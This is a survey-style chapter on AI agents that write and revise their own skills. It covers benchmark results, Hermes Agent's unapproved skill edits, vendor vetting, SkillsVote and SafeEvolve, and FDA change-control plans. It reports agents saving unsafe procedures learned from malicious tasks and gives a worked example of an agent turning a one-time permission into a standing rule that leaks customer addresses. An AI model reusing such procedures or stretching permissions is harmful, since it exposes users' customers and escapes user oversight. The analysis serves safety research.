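### What happens when models write skills without testing them

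*SkillsBench* measures whether skills improve performance at all. In its first edition, cited in the first section, skills that agents wrote themselves lowered scores by 1.3 points. A later edition (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 87 tasks from eight fields with and without skills that people had selected, and graded every result with an automatic test. Across 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, the selected skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

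On three of these combinations, the researchers also had the agent use a skill-writing tool from Anthropic to write its own skills before each task. The table gives the change in percentage points compared with using no skills.

| Agent | Skills it wrote itself | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | −8.1 | +18.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | −11.3 | +19.7 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | −11.5 | +24.8 |

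Li, Liu and colleagues give three reasons for the losses. Sometimes the agent never found the skills it had written, sometimes writing them took effort away from the task, and sometimes the agent had confidently written skills that were wrong.

The agents in this experiment wrote their skills before trying the task, and nobody tested the skills. Voyager and SkillWeaver save a procedure only after an attempt appears to have worked. SkillsBench is therefore evidence against admitting untested skills, but not against learning from success. Its average gain from curated skills is probably larger than the gain on arbitrary tasks, because the researchers dropped candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Jiang and colleagues report that curated skills lowered scores on 16 of the 84 tasks in the first edition of SkillsBench, one of them by 39.3 points.

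Self-written skills may not always cause losses either. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) tested financial tasks and found that curated skills raised the mean score from 0.366 to 0.528, while self-written ones raised it only to 0.371, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. *FinSkillBench* (2026) reports that, excluding one model, agents loaded their own skills in 97.7% of runs but rarely became more accurate, so in finance, at least, the problem was not a failure to find the skills.

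### Revision after testing changes the result

Later experiments suggest that models can write good skills if they can revise them after feedback. In *SkillAxe* (2026), a single round of evaluation and improvement closed 47% to 67% of the gap between model-written and human-written skills, depending on the grading method. However, the system evaluated each skill on the task it was meant for, so the gain may not carry over to other tasks.

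*Skill∞* (2026) describes a system that optimises skills automatically. With GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, the pass rate on SkillsBench was 45.5% without skills, 42.9% with skills the model wrote for itself, 56.4% with curated skills and 60.7% with the optimised ones. Curated skills still scored higher in cybersecurity, natural science and finance. Much of the optimised skills' overall advantage over curated ones came from mathematics, where they scored 92.0% against 40.0%. The comparison used only one model.

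So it is no longer safe to say that people write better skills than models do. The contrast between 42.9% and 60.7% suggests that what happens between the first draft and admission matters more than whether a person or a model wrote the draft. (The figures from different papers are not directly comparable. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out that SkillsBench has changed its tasks, and that even some tasks with the same name now have different instructions or skills.)

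The choice of model also matters. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 solved tasks first, and the system turned Opus's verified runs into skills for weaker models. On a set of banking tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5 at its low effort setting improved from 19.1% to 28.9%. GPT-6 Luna improved at all three effort settings, but only the gain at the lowest setting remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

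Revision can also make a skill worse. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026) tested six existing skill-rewriting methods on tasks not used for the rewriting. In 10 of 36 results, the agent did worse than with no skill. A revised skill that does better on its practice tasks therefore still needs testing on other tasks before it replaces the old version.

All of these studies measured whether agents completed tasks, not what else the agents bought, deleted or disclosed along the way.

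### When the library grows

Voyager's retrieval worked well at the scale of one game. In a test with 309 samples, the five functions it retrieved included the right one 96.5% of the time. Public skill collections are far larger than Voyager's. Zhou and colleagues list one platform with more than 700,000 skills, and Li, Liu and colleagues counted about two million across their sources, though some may be duplicates.

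*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) used 84 SkillsBench tasks to test how agents perform when they have to choose which skills to load. It first told the agent to load all the curated skills, then let the agent choose among them, and finally mixed in distracting skills from a collection of 34,000. Performance dropped substantially across the three settings, even though the right skills were available in each. SkillsBench found that discovering skills was usually not the main obstacle, but it gave agents only the few skills that belonged to the task. Good skills can therefore become much less useful in a large library, even if nobody changes them.

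Li's survey covers work up to the end of May 2026 and grades the evidence for its conclusions from A to D. Grade A requires several controlled ablations, or one clean ablation with independent support. Grade B requires one controlled study or a strong measurement from a benchmark or deployment. Grade C means that benchmarks point the same way without isolating the cause, and grade D means only that several systems share a design. By these definitions, Voyager's experiment without the critic would be at most grade B evidence for checking skills before admission, and arguably lower, since the critic also controlled when the agent moved on to the next task.

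Li finds repeated evidence across the literature that admission and repair both matter, and that retrieval can get worse as a library grows if the agent searches it as one flat list. Li also describes a benchmark in which agents used their skills often but benefited little, much like the agents in *FinSkillBench*. Usage counts are therefore a poor reason to keep a skill, and a reviewer has to compare runs with and without the skill to know whether it still helps. SkillsVote, a later system, also gathers evidence while agents use their skills.

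Li criticises current benchmarks for often reporting only final performance and not how the skill library changed. A final score can rise while some skills stop working, others go unused and a few do damage that the score does not measure. An operator needs results for each version of each skill to decide which skills to repair or retire.

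## Hermes Agent: a released agent that writes its own skills

Hermes Agent, from the company Nous Research, writes skills on people's own computers, whereas Voyager played a game and SkillWeaver practised mostly on simulated websites. According to Nous Research's *Hermes Agent*, it is an open-source agent that runs in a terminal, a desktop app or a messaging service and works with models from many providers. The newest version listed in Releasebot's *Nous Research Release Notes* (2026) is a test build of v0.23.4 from 25 November 2026.

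By default, Hermes saves and revises skills without asking anyone. Users can change this and undo most of the agent's changes to its library, but they have to know which settings to look for.

### What makes Hermes write a skill

Hermes has standing instructions to save any non-trivial procedure for reuse. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, Hermes does this when it has worked out a series of steps worth repeating, when it has found a way past errors, or when the user has corrected its approach. Users can also request a skill with the `/learn` command, pointing Hermes to a folder, a web page or the conversation they have just had.

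Other skills come from a background review, which runs about every ten turns. Source code quoted in BestHub's *Execution → Observation → Reflection → Improvement* shows that the reviewer is a copy of the agent, running on the same model and limited to 16 steps. According to a summary of the release notes on the website Open Orchestrators, the reviewer follows a rubric, prioritises updating the skill the agent has just used, and has tools only for memory and skills.

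So the same model does the task, decides what to learn from it and writes the skill. Voyager also used one model for several roles, but its critic checked the state of the game before Voyager saved a skill. Nous Research describes no step in which Hermes runs a new skill before saving it. A program checks the skill's form and warns about problems such as a main file longer than about 24,000 characters, but it never blocks a skill.

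The review can also rewrite existing skills, including ones the user wrote by hand or downloaded, as Nous Research's *Curator* explains. Once the review edits a downloaded skill, Hermes treats it as locally modified and stops replacing it with newer versions. If the publisher later fixes a security problem, the user won't get the fix without forcing the update.

Hermes stores new skills in `~/.hermes/skills/` unless the user chooses another folder. They are available in later sessions, but Nous Research does not say whether the agent can use a new skill in the session that produced it. According to agentskill.sh, the `/reload-skills` command searches the folder again for added or removed skills, which suggests that a running session does not always detect these changes.

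### What the user can control

| Control | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of skill changes | Off | Holds each change until the user approves or rejects it |
| Scan of skills the agent writes | Off | Asks the user about text that looks dangerous |
| Scan of skills from online collections | On | Blocks a skill that the scanner rates as dangerous |
| Change ledger | On | Records each change so that the user can reverse it |
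| Archiving of unused skills | On | Moves them out of the active library |
| Merging of similar skills | Off | Has a model combine skills that overlap |

When approval is switched on, Hermes holds every proposed change until the user approves it, whether it comes from the main agent or the background review. The user sees a one-line summary and can open a diff, which marks every line added or removed. Messaging apps show only part of a long diff, so a user approving from a phone may not have seen all of the text. Nous Research does not mention showing the user a test result or the conversation that led to the skill.

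The approval setting covers changes that the agent makes with its skill-editing tool. But skills are ordinary files, and by default the agent can reach the same files as its user. Nous Research does not say in its description of the setting whether Hermes would also hold back an edit the agent made with a terminal command.

The scanner for the agent's own skills looks for signs of password theft, hidden instructions and similar attacks. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Configuration* explains that it is off by default because it raised too many false alarms about legitimate work, such as procedures that mention an API key. That is a fair reason, but leaving the scanner off means the background review can edit a downloaded skill that has passed its scan, and the edited version is not scanned again.

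Hermes is well equipped to undo changes. The ledger records who made each change (the user, the agent or a background process), the session it came from where known, and the files before and after. A single command reverses one change and can restore a deleted skill. However, a change goes ahead even if Hermes fails to write its ledger entry. The ledger also drops its oldest entries once it has grown past 5 MB and compacting it no longer helps.

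Retirement is mostly automatic. A process called the curator runs about once a week when the agent is idle, marks unused skills as stale and later archives them. It never deletes them, and the user can restore them at any time. The documentation's list of default settings gives 14 days before a skill goes stale and 30 before it is archived, but a later passage on the same page gives 30 and 90 days, as does CodeCut's independent test, *Hermes Agent Can Write Its Own Skills*. A skill that someone needs once a month could be archived between uses under the shorter limits but not under the longer ones.

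By default, the curator manages only skills that the background review created. It ignores skills that the main agent saved during a conversation, on the grounds that the user directed the agent to save them, even though the agent's standing instructions tell it to save such skills without being asked. In a sample status report from Nous Research, the curator manages 43 skills and ignores 112. Users can choose to have it manage the ignored skills too.

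The curator also archives skills for lack of use, not for doing harm. Hermes counts how often the agent loads a skill but, as far as Nous Research describes, doesn't record whether the task then went well. The curator will therefore keep a bad skill that the agent uses every week.

Users can pin a skill to stop the agent from deleting or archiving it, but the agent can still rewrite its contents. To keep a skill exactly as it is, users can switch on approval or make the file read-only for the agent.

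### One skill from the first task to its reuse

A shop owner asks Hermes to tidy a file of March orders and put it in a folder she shares with her accountant. Hermes removes the customers' home addresses. She tells it to put them back, because the accountant is looking into a disputed delivery charge. Hermes does so and the task is finished. With the default settings, this could happen next:

1. The shop owner has corrected the agent, which is one of the occasions for writing a skill. She could prevent the problem now by saying that the accountant needs the addresses only this once, but she has little reason to think of it.
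2. The background review writes a skill for sharing orders, which includes the step "keep customer addresses, because the accountant needs them". Hermes saves it immediately. If she had switched on approval, she could read the diff and reject it.
3. Before the next use, she can edit the skill, archive it or reverse the change through the ledger. All of these depend on her knowing that the skill exists.
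4. In April, she opens a new session and asks Hermes to share the month's orders with the accountant. Hermes finds the skill by its description, loads it and keeps the addresses in the file. She could still tell it to leave them out. Nous Research describes no request for permission when the agent uses a skill for the first time.
5. Hermes copies the file to the shared folder. It does ask before running commands that it considers dangerous, according to Nous Research's *Running Hermes on a Personal or Work Machine*, but copying a file is unlikely to be one of them.
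6. She notices the addresses and reverses the change to the library. This protects the customers in May's file, but the accountant already has the addresses from April.

Nous Research's guidelines for writing skills make the mistake in the second step more likely. They call for general rules, each with a short reason, and exclude dates, quoted conversation and accounts of what happened. This keeps skills short and widely useful. But it also removes the fact that the addresses were for a dispute in March, which is the only fact that would have shown the rule to be an exception.

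The shop owner would be a good reviewer if she read the diff the same day, because she would still remember why she asked for the addresses, which no outside expert would know. But that memory fades quickly, and Hermes holds unapproved changes indefinitely, so she might not read this one until weeks later.

Nobody in this example meant any harm. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, by contrast, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave several agents malicious tasks to learn from. Hermes's built-in skill writing was among the methods that saved unsafe procedures.

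### What NVIDIA and Google check before publication

Companies that publish skills for strangers have more time to check them and more to lose if one is unsafe. NVIDIA publishes skills that teach agents to use its software. Each skill belongs to a product team. Before publication, NVIDIA runs it through a scanner called SkillSpector, which looks for ordinary software risks, such as vulnerable dependencies, and risks specific to agents, such as hidden instructions. The scanner also checks whether what the skill's files do matches its description.

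NVIDIA then adds a skill card, a structured record of the skill's developer, dependencies, and known limitations and risks. Finally, it signs the skill's files cryptographically, so that anyone who downloads them can check that they come from NVIDIA and that nobody has changed them. The signature does not show whether the skill works. NVIDIA says standardised measurements of quality, such as how often agents complete their tasks, will come next.

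The company also claims that the card removes the need to audit each skill by hand before installing it. That claim is too strong, because the publisher writes the card, and NVIDIA notes that software can generate all of the card's required fields for a person to verify.

Hermes offers NVIDIA's skill collection as one of its default sources. If the background review edits one of these skills, the skill no longer matches its signature, and checking it again will show the mismatch. But the command in NVIDIA's instructions makes the checking program ignore unsigned files, so the check would still pass if Hermes had added a file to the folder.

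Google puts more weight on whether a skill helps. *Behind the scenes* (Samborski, 2026) describes how the company runs its collection of skills for Google products. Anyone who writes a skill has to supply several test cases, each with a prompt and a list of expectations. Google runs agents on these cases with and without the skill and compares answer quality, the share of tasks completed, time taken and tokens used. It repeats the tests with different agent software, and reruns them every week because a skill can stop working when a product or a model changes. A named owner has to repair any skill that stops working.

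This is the same comparison as in SkillsBench, applied to every skill before release. It would catch a skill that makes agents perform worse, which a scan or a signature would not. Samborski does not publish the results or say how large an improvement a skill needs to show. None of the measures he lists covers side effects, unless an author includes them in the expectations. Google also removes the tests and ownership information before it publishes a skill, so outsiders cannot check either.

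### Which checks suit a skill written minutes ago

A signature proves where a skill came from, which matters when strangers share skills. The shop owner doesn't need that proof for a skill written on her own computer, but she does need to know whether it has changed since she last read it. Hermes's ledger can already show this because it stores a fingerprint of each file before and after every change.

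Scanning is quick enough to run on every new skill, but it would not have helped here because a sentence about keeping addresses contains no attack. NVIDIA's check for a mismatch between purpose and behaviour is more relevant, but this skill behaves exactly as described.

A short version of the skill card would suit the shop owner better than any other part of NVIDIA's procedure. It could list what the skill reads, what it sends and to whom, and which conversation it came from. She would notice "Sends customers' home addresses to the accountant" more easily in a four-line list than in a long diff. The agent would have to write the card, so the card could contain the same mistakes as the skill, but she knows her business well enough to spot many of them.

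Google's comparison is the hardest to scale down. With five test cases, each run three times with the skill and three times without it, a new skill would need 30 runs, perhaps more than it will ever get in real use. The only real example to test it on is also the task it came from. If Hermes repeated the March task with the new skill, the result would be perfect, including the addresses. A more useful test would be a single request that differs in one respect, such as sharing April's orders when there is no dispute. Hermes could run it on a copy of the files and show her the result. She would not need weekly tests, because she will probably notice when a skill she relies on stops working.

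The full comparison becomes worthwhile once other people depend on the skill. This can easily happen with Hermes, because one setting makes the agent save all new skills in a different folder, and Nous Research suggests using it for a folder shared across a group of machines. Colleagues whose agents read that folder would receive the shop owner's skill as soon as Hermes writes it, and by default neither she nor they would have reviewed it.

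## SkillsVote and SafeEvolve: checks when a skill is written and when it is used

Unlike Hermes, two systems from 2026 record task outcomes and act on them. SkillsVote uses the outcomes to decide which lessons enter the library, and SafeEvolve uses them to remove skills that have contributed to harm.

### How SkillsVote assigns credit

An agent can succeed with a skill loaded even though the skill did not help, because it may have ignored the skill or worked around a mistake in it. *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that identifies what led to a success before it changes the skill library.

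After each task, SkillsVote splits the record of the agent's actions into subtasks. Each subtask has one goal, one main kind of evidence for whether it succeeded, and at most one associated skill. A new subtask begins only when one of these changes, so a subtask can contain many commands. For each subtask, a model records the result and its main cause, any lines of a skill that the agent relied on, and any discovery that could be useful again.

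| What happened in the subtask | Possible change to the library |
|---|---|
| The agent succeeded without looking at a skill | Create a skill |
| The agent looked at a skill, did not use it, and succeeded | Create a skill |
| The agent used a skill, worked out something more, and succeeded | Edit that skill or create another |
| The agent failed, for whatever reason | None |
| The evidence does not show whether the agent succeeded | None |

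In SkillsVote, a success can change the skill library only if it includes a reusable discovery. SkillsVote merges discoveries that point to the same change, and may still leave the library unchanged. It saves a backup before editing a skill.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent set up a website with the Apache web server, and SkillsVote saved a skill for doing this. On a later task, the agent followed the skill but found that the usual command for starting services was missing, so it used another. SkillsVote added this alternative to the skill. The agent then used the revised skill for a different job, setting up a server that publishes files whenever someone uploads them.

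These rules keep lucky and unexplained results out of the library, but they also discard useful evidence. SkillsVote has a category for failures caused mainly by the skill itself, but these do not trigger an update either. A bad instruction can therefore stay in place until the agent succeeds despite it and SkillsVote detects the error. The possible actions include creating, editing and skipping, but not deleting.

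SkillsVote has the same agent that did the work assign the credit, by resuming its original session and asking it to explain the outcome. Liu and colleagues argue that this is the only way to keep the model's earlier reasoning, which commercial providers often encrypt. The agent knows things that an outside reviewer would not, but it has to judge its own work, as in Hermes. SkillsVote also gives it the number of tests that passed and failed, which provides some independent evidence but does not show which subtask caused a failure.

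SkillsVote makes another check before each task. A separate agent searches the library, reads the skill files and passes on a small selection with advice on how to combine them. If the agent repeatedly fails to give a valid answer, the system loads every candidate skill. This fallback keeps a benchmark running, but a safety check should not work this way, because a broken reviewer would let every skill through.

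### What the benchmark gains show

Liu and colleagues tested SkillsVote on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Pro (731 programming tasks). The library started empty and grew as the agent worked. They compared SkillsVote with an agent that had no skills and with a simpler system that used a single prompt to turn each finished run into skills.

| Benchmark and model | No skills | SkillsVote | Single prompt |
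|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.2 | 51.1% | 53.7% | 53.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 mini | 51.7% | 52.8% | 47.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 80.7% | 78.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 47.6% | 50.3% | 48.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.4 mini | 46.9% | 49.5% | 49.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.5 | 58.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% |

SkillsVote improved the overall score in all six comparisons, whereas the simpler system lowered it in three. This is reasonable evidence for assigning credit before saving a lesson. But the gains are small, and on both benchmarks they were smallest with GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models. The 1.2-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro amounts to about nine tasks, and each configuration ran only once on that benchmark. On the hard Terminal-Bench tasks, GPT-5.2 did worse with SkillsVote, falling from 40.7% to 34.0%.

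A library that SkillsVote had built beforehand from 48 related tasks worked better, and GPT-5.2 reached 58.9% on Terminal-Bench with it. Selecting skills before each task also helped. In an analysis of the hard tasks, loading an entire library that was still growing raised scores by 3.3 points on some tasks and lowered them by 6.7 on others. With selection, the gains and losses were both 6.0 points, so there was no net loss or gain.

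Selection gets harder as the library grows. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 had to name ten skills for each of 75 queries. It included every skill the query needed for 90.7% of queries when the library had 1,000 skills, and for 62.7% when it had 79,141.

All these results measure usefulness. SkillsVote checks whether the agent succeeded and why, but not whether the task was acceptable. Mao and colleagues included it in their benchmark of malicious tasks, counting each completed task as a success, and it saved unsafe skills with all four agents they tested. They chose this scoring, but it is consistent with SkillsVote's admission rule, which treats a procedure for sending out private files as a reusable discovery if the user asked for it and it worked.

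### What SafeEvolve can change in a new skill

SafeEvolve, which Mao and colleagues propose as a remedy, adds checks for harm to an existing system that writes skills. When that system proposes a new or revised skill, the following happens:

1. A model called the critic reads the skill, the task it came from and its provenance record. The record covers the skill's origin, revisions, earlier audits and results in use. The critic gives the skill a risk score between 0 and 1 and marks any unsafe passages.
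2. A model called the deleter removes those passages or narrows a rule that is too general. It may not add anything.
3. The critic scores the edited version. SafeEvolve accepts it if the agent can still load it and the risk score has fallen. There can be two rounds of editing.
4. If neither round lowers the risk, the original skill enters the library with the audit attached to its record.

Allowing only deletions limits the harm a mistaken reviewer can do. The deleter cannot add a dangerous step, and a person can check its work by reading what it removed. This process might also have helped the shop owner in the previous example, whose agent saved a rule to keep customers' addresses in every file for her accountant. The critic is given the original task, so it could mark the rule as too general, and the deleter could limit it to the March file.

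SkillWeaver's `express_checkout` function, which places an order without checking the price or the address, is harder to repair. It needs a step that asks the user to confirm, but the deleter is not allowed to add one. The deleter could remove the final click, but then the function would no longer place the order. The critic might not mark the function, because it is instructed not to treat a missing safeguard as a risk in itself.

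Because of the fourth step, the critic cannot keep a skill out of the library. SafeEvolve partly makes up for this after each round of updates by retiring any skill whose risk is 0.6 or higher. A very risky original should therefore not stay for long, but a skill with a risk of 0.5 remains available.

### Ranking, retirement and quarantine

When the agent needs skills for a task, SafeEvolve ranks them by estimated usefulness minus risk. A skill with usefulness 0.9 and risk 0.5 scores 0.4, so it ranks above a less risky skill with usefulness 0.5 and risk 0.2, which scores 0.3. SafeEvolve uses the same calculation to decide which skill to drop when the library exceeds 32 skills.

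If a task ends in harm, SafeEvolve gives one mark to every skill the agent retrieved for it, and it retires a skill after two marks. It also retires skills whose usefulness is below 0.35 after two uses. In the experiments, 169 skills reached two marks, and agents never retrieved them again. When the researchers switched off the two-mark rule, 150 skills reached two marks, and agents retrieved 144 of them again.

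This works only if someone or something recognises the harm. The shop owner's agent could send addresses to the accountant twice before SafeEvolve retired the skill, and more often if nobody reported the problem. SafeEvolve also doesn't separate the contributions of skills that cause harm together. If the rescue drone's photoScan and fileReport were skills and together caused it to transmit photographs twice, SafeEvolve would retire both, although either is safe without the other. SkillsVote's division into subtasks could help to assign blame more precisely, but SkillsVote uses it only to learn from successes.

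A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, tries to preserve more of what makes a skill useful. Its deleter has to keep the harmless steps and the structure of the original. Before the repaired version can replace the original, the agent has to run it on a small set of harmless tasks. If usefulness changes by

ΔU = U(repaired) − U(original)

then ΔU must be at least as high as a threshold that the researchers set using separate development tasks. If the repair fails this test, SafeEvolve-UP goes back to the original and can place it in soft quarantine, a hold that the system can reverse.

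Skills already in use also go through stages. The first risky use lowers a skill's ranking, repeated risky use leads to quarantine, and stronger evidence leads to retirement. Reversible stages are useful when the evidence is uncertain, because a wrong decision does less harm. Quarantine would also be a good time for a person to review a skill, since the system has already found a reason for concern and the agent does not need an immediate answer.

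### How SafeEvolve compares with other protections

Mao and colleagues tested SafeEvolve on the agent OpenClaw with two systems that write skills, AutoSkill and EvoSkill. Each of 25 trials began with a learning phase that mixed malicious and harmless tasks and ended with three harmless tasks in a new session, where only the skill library remained. That makes 75 final runs per system and 150 per row of the table. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

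| Protection | Agent retrieved an unsafe skill | Run caused harm | Agent completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 (35.3%) | 32 (21.3%) | 80 (53.3%) |
| Usefulness only | 46 (30.7%) | 12 (8.0%) | 108 (72.0%) |
| ClawKeeper | 38 (25.3%) | 11 (7.3%) | 89 (59.3%) |
| SecureClaw | 37 (24.7%) | 7 (4.7%) | 90 (60.0%) |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 17 (11.3%) | 8 (5.3%) | 78 (52.0%) |
| SafeEvolve | 13 (8.7%) | 6 (4.0%) | 61 (40.7%) |

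SecureClaw checks an OpenClaw installation against fixed security rules. ClawKeeper combines safety skills, plug-ins and a separate monitoring program. The usefulness-only version is a control that ranks and retires skills as SafeEvolve does, but without information about harm.

All five protections reduced harm considerably. SafeEvolve had the lowest figure, but it beat SecureClaw by only one run. The model that judged whether a run was harmful disagreed with the majority of human reviewers on 30 of 450 runs in a validation test, so a difference of one run is no basis for preferring SafeEvolve. The difference in usefulness is much larger, since the agent completed 29 more tasks with SecureClaw than with SafeEvolve.

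Mao and colleagues report in their abstract that SafeEvolve keeps usefulness within 0.4 points, but this figure is for the learning phase, where the agent completed 58.0% of the harmless tasks instead of 58.4%. In the final session, the loss was 12.7 points. The remaining skills were still worth having, because without any learned skills the agent completed only about 24% of the final tasks, according to a second judge.

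Most of the loss appears to come from retirement. When the researchers switched off retirement for harmful use, completed tasks rose from 61 to 91, while harmful runs rose only from 6 to 8. A likely reason is that skills were blamed indiscriminately. Half the tasks in the learning phase were malicious, and about two thirds of those ended in harm, so skills with legitimate uses could easily collect two marks. An agent that rarely receives malicious requests might lose less.

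The two skill-writing systems also differed in a way the averages don't show. With EvoSkill, the usefulness-only control reduced harmful runs from 21 to none. With AutoSkill, there were 12 harmful runs under that control, 11 with no protection, 7 with SecureClaw and 5 with SafeEvolve. Information about harm therefore seems to matter with AutoSkill, although the numbers are small.

The deleter also seems to have helped with AutoSkill, because removing it raised harmful runs from 5 to 11. With EvoSkill, it made only three repairs in the whole experiment, too few to judge its effect.

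SafeEvolve has a clearer advantage in keeping unsafe skills away from the agent. With SecureClaw, the agent retrieved an unsafe skill almost three times as often as with SafeEvolve, though harm seldom followed. An operator planning to move the library to an agent without SecureClaw would have good reason to prefer SafeEvolve's library, but Mao and colleagues did not test such a move.

None of the protections much reduced how often the agent completed the malicious requests themselves. In the learning phase, it completed between 66% and 69% of them, compared with 70% without protection. Checking skills can stop a harmful request from affecting later tasks, but the operator needs other safeguards against the original request.

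### Recording what a stored item may authorise

SafeEvolve's provenance record shows where a skill came from and how it performed, but not who authorised its use or for which tasks. Chen and colleagues argue in their October 2026 survey that permission to store something and permission to act on it require separate decisions.

They give the example of an instruction to choose the fastest option for a user even if it costs more. On a web page, this is an untrusted claim. As a stored preference, it helps personalise the agent's answers. As part of a template for calling a tool, it can determine what the agent buys. The same words have more influence on what the agent does at each step, so approval for one use should not carry over to the next.

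Chen and colleagues call such a step a promotion and set four conditions for it. An authority must permit the new role, and the original limits, such as those on privacy and scope, must still apply in it. The system must not have discarded evidence against the new use. Anything the system derived from the original must also remain traceable.

The shop owner's rule about addresses would fail at the first condition, because she authorised Hermes to include them in only one file. A provenance record for the skill could list her as the person who gave permission, limit that permission to the March orders and link to the conversation. When Hermes retrieved the skill in April, it could see that the permission didn't cover the new task and ask her. This depends on Hermes recording the permission correctly, so it would help if she confirmed that entry when Hermes saved the skill.

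Permission can also expire when the agent changes. Chen and colleagues describe a proposal by Zhang and Zhang to specify which changes to an agent leave an existing permission valid, and to set a fixed limit on what that permission can allow. For example, if the shop owner connected Hermes to a new file-sending service, the permission she had already given it to share a file in a particular folder might expire even though the skill had not changed.

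Tracing matters most when someone retires a skill. If Hermes has used the addresses rule to write a broader skill for sharing business records, archiving the addresses rule leaves the broader skill in use. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on whether existing methods can repair everything a system has derived from a faulty item, or whether the fault comes back when learning resumes. SafeEvolve's experiment does not settle this either, because learning stopped before the final session.

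### Judging a skill together with its neighbours

Chen and colleagues also argue that reviewers should not judge skills only in isolation. They cite research in which several installed skills, each incomplete, together produced a harmful workflow, and conclude that a skill's record should include the other installed procedures it depends on. The cited research adds evidence from language-model agents to the formal case for reviewing a planner's whole library.

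SafeEvolve does not make this comparison. Its critic reads a skill's own history but not the other skills in the library. SkillsVote edits existing skills one at a time. Its selection agent considers how skills fit together, but only to cover the task and avoid overlap.

Checking every combination in advance would be impractical. AutoSkill can retrieve five skills for a task, and a library of 32 skills, the most that SafeEvolve allows, contains 201,376 different sets of five. But the agent loads only one set at a time, so a critic could read that set just before the task begins, together with the request and the recorded permissions. If the combination went beyond the request or those permissions, the critic could remove a skill or ask the user.

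Such a check would miss harm spread over several tasks, as when the rescue drone sends photographs left over from an earlier mission. To catch this, the critic would also need a record of what earlier tasks left in the drone's memory.

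## Medical-device and EU rules that approve a plan for change in advance

In the cases so far, any review of a new method or skill happens after someone proposes it. Regulators of medical software have tried approving planned changes in advance. Manufacturers often want to retrain their software on new patient data, and a full official review of every version would be slow. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can therefore approve a plan that sets out which changes a manufacturer will make and how it will test them, and the manufacturer may then make those changes without asking again. The EU's AI Act contains a similar exemption.

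### What the US statute allows

The riskiest medical devices need FDA approval before they go on sale. Many others need only clearance. To get it, the manufacturer must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally requires a new submission.

Congress created an exception in December 2022. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in *Title 21—Food and Drugs* of the U.S. Code, lets a manufacturer change a device without a new submission if the change is consistent with an authorised predetermined change control plan. The device must already be safe and effective without any of the planned changes. A cleared device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate.

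The statute also keeps planned changes from shifting the standard of comparison for new devices. If a new device's predicate has such a plan, the comparison must be with the predicate as it was before the planned changes. A modified version can become a predicate only after FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

FDA explained how to write a plan for AI-enabled software in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). Unlike the statute, this guidance is not binding. The current edition is from August 2025. The details below follow the 2024 text, but a summary of the 2025 edition by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) describes the same rules on labelling, predicates and changes to the plan itself.

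### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. A manufacturer might plan to retrain the software to make it more accurate, support more types of scanner, or improve results for one group of patients. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the software, whether updates will install automatically, and whether they will differ between hospitals.

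The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It covers data collection, retraining, performance tests and the update itself. The manufacturer sets the pass criteria in advance and keeps the test data away from the developers. If a change fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. It may test again only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

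The third part, the impact assessment, assesses the benefits and risks of each change by itself, how the changes affect one another, and the combined effect of making them all. Neither reviewer of the rescue drone's photoScan and fileReport asked about the combined effect.

### From an authorised device to a worked example

The heart-imaging program Caption Interpretation is an example of an authorised product that includes such a plan. The program estimates ejection fraction, the share of blood that a chamber of the heart pumps out with each beat. In February 2023, FDA created a new category for this kind of software. Its *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software* defines the category to include planned modifications within the device's design specifications.

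The rules for the category, reproduced in Innolitics' *Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software*, require the label to disclose that the device has a plan for change. The label must also describe the changes made so far, the current performance and the version history, and explain how users will learn about updates. A hospital can therefore find out whether its software has changed since FDA first examined it.

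These documents define the category but do not list specific planned changes, so one of the hypothetical examples in FDA's guidance better shows a change from start to finish. In it, software monitors intensive-care patients' heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the software to give fewer false alarms. Its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, must not fall more than a set margin below the original device's.

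FDA leaves the figures open. Suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 2 percentage points. The retrained version passes this part of the test if the whole confidence interval for

sensitivity of the new version − sensitivity of the original

lies above −2 points. If the new version detects 89.5% of emergencies, the estimated loss is only half a point. But with 1,000 emergencies for each version, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3.2 to +2.2 points, so the change fails. With 5,000 each, the interval runs from about −1.7 to +0.7, and the change passes. (These figures assume separate sets of emergencies for the two versions.) A manufacturer that kept adding cases until the result looked good would weaken the test, which is one reason why FDA asks how it will determine the sample size.

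If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the manufacturer can release the new version without FDA's permission. It updates the label, informs users and documents the change in its own quality system.

The comparison with the original matters more as updates accumulate. Suppose each retraining lowers the monitor's sensitivity by 1.5 points. Every update would stay within the margin if compared only with the previous version, yet the monitor would have lost 7.5 points after five updates. A comparison with the original would show by the second update that the loss had reached 3 points, which is outside the margin. FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original and the most recent version.

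### Changes that need a new submission

The same guidance includes several changes that a manufacturer might think its plan covers:

| Device | Change | New submission? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Fewer false alarms, tested as planned | No |
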